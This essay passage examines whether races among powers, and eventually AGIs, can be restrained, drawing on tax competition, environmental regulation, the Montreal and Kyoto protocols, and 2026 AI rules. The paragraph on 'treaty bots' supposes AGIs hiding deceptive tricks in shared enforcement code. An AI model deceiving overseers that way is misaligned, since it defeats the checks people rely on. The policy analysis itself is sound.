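Assadi's third condition, strong defence, is the only remedy here that doesn't require anyone else's agreement. His example is the Andaman Islands, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. If defence were similarly strong in future, a group could compete until it had secured enough resources, then turn to music or philosophy without fear. In the very long run, the expansion of the universe may protect such groups by cutting clusters of galaxies off from one another.

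Competitive selection does not resume for a group that nobody can reach or harm. But the islanders lost that safety as soon as ships improved, so the defensive advantage has to be permanent. Defence also leaves each group with whatever share it held when the race ended. It protects a local tyrant from outsiders as well as it protects a community of artists. Assadi adds that people would have to give up present consumption for benefits far in the future, and he isn't sure they would.

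### Whether governments race to the bottom

Competition among governments for business is a partial precedent for selection among powers. Alexander used tax cuts as an example of a race that harms everyone who takes part, and the evidence partly supports him. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008) studied 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999 and found that when the average headline rate elsewhere fell by one percentage point, a country tended to cut its own by about 0.7 points.

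The race slows down by itself because countries respond to a tax cut with a smaller one. Suppose each country sets its corporate tax rate at a fixed amount plus 0.7 times the others' average. If something lowers the fixed amount by 3 points everywhere, rates eventually fall by 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10 points. Competition more than triples the initial drop, but it doesn't drive rates to zero. Devereux, Griffith and Klemm (2002), in *Corporate Income Tax Reforms and International Tax Competition*, found that corporate tax revenue had stayed broadly stable as a share of national income since 1965. Governments had cut rates but also taxed a broader range of profits.

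Evidence from environmental regulation gives the pessimists less support. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, found that US states adjusted their enforcement of federal pollution laws in response to competing states, but not only by becoming laxer, as a race to the bottom would predict. Vogel (1995) argued in *Trading Up* that trade can raise standards. California set strict limits on car exhaust, so carmakers who wanted to sell there had to build cleaner cars, which other states could then require.

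These cases show that governments can use access to a large market to impose their values on rivals. They are weak evidence about AGIs, because the governments involved had voters to please and plenty of money. Firms also had reasons to stay in a strict state, such as its skilled workers, while an AGI worker could move to a laxer country in seconds.

Governments have also tried to stop the tax race. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories backed a minimum rate of 15% on large multinational companies. If one country charged less, others could collect the difference, so a low rate would no longer attract profits. This changes which tax policies competition rewards, without a world government. But the rule was weakest against the most powerful country. In 2025, after the United States objected, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt companies with American parents from the main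 parts of the scheme.

### A treaty that held and one that failed

Small groups can sometimes coordinate without a ruler. Assadi cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's account of the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s they limited licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for starting places. Each boat moved along one spot every day. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, which was easier because everyone could see who was fishing where.

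Governments also cooperated to protect the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. The protocol restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country could gain little by refusing to join. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and the few companies that made most of the chemicals could sell substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. When emissions of one banned chemical rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists detected the increase in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again.

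The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 tried to limit greenhouse gases and did much worse. It set targets only for industrialized countries, and the United States never ratified it. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30%, but it could avoid this by refusing a target for that period. In 2011, Canada announced that it would withdraw. Its environment minister estimated that compliance would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, and there was no fine for leaving. Most countries that still had targets met them, at least on paper, but world emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

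An agreement to restrain AGIs would resemble the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in that a few companies dominate production, in this case of the most advanced chips and models. Its cost would be more like that of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, because AGI could be as valuable as fossil fuels and there is no equally profitable substitute.

Some of Kyoto's faults may be fixable. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries should deposit large sums before an environmental treaty takes effect and forfeit them if they break it. If Canada had deposited 20 billion dollars, withdrawing would have cost it more than complying. But a country that expects to win the race to AGI might willingly forfeit any deposit it could afford.

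Assadi also discusses "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement automatically. The rivals would find it hard to trust the shared design. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write code for checking nuclear warheads that would look correct but give false results. The winner's program could pass an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead. AGIs might be better at both finding and hiding such tricks.

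### Current rules

The same three questions apply to today's AI rules: whom do they bind, what happens to those who break them, and what does a rival gain by staying outside them?

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Enforcement | Gain from staying outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based | Fines and orders to withdraw products | Freedom from the rules, at the price of European customers |
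| White House accord | Six American companies that signed it | None in law | Lower costs, perhaps at some price in reputation |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | None | Nothing so far |

The EU AI Act is the only one of the three with legal penalties. Makers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €1.2 billion for a company with sales of €40 billion. Like California's exhaust rules, the act relies on access to a large market. It does not cover systems built only for military or national security purposes, where Hendrycks expects the pressure to be strongest. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that technical standards were not ready and that simpler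 rules would make European companies more competitive.

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. If auditors publish their findings, the accord might still help by letting each company check that its rivals are bearing similar costs, though no foreign developers have signed it.

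The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The talks include the two countries whose rivalry matters most, but the agreement as announced sets no binding limits on either. The Montreal Protocol also grew out of a convention without binding limits, signed in 1985, as did the Kyoto Protocol, which followed the 1992 climate convention.
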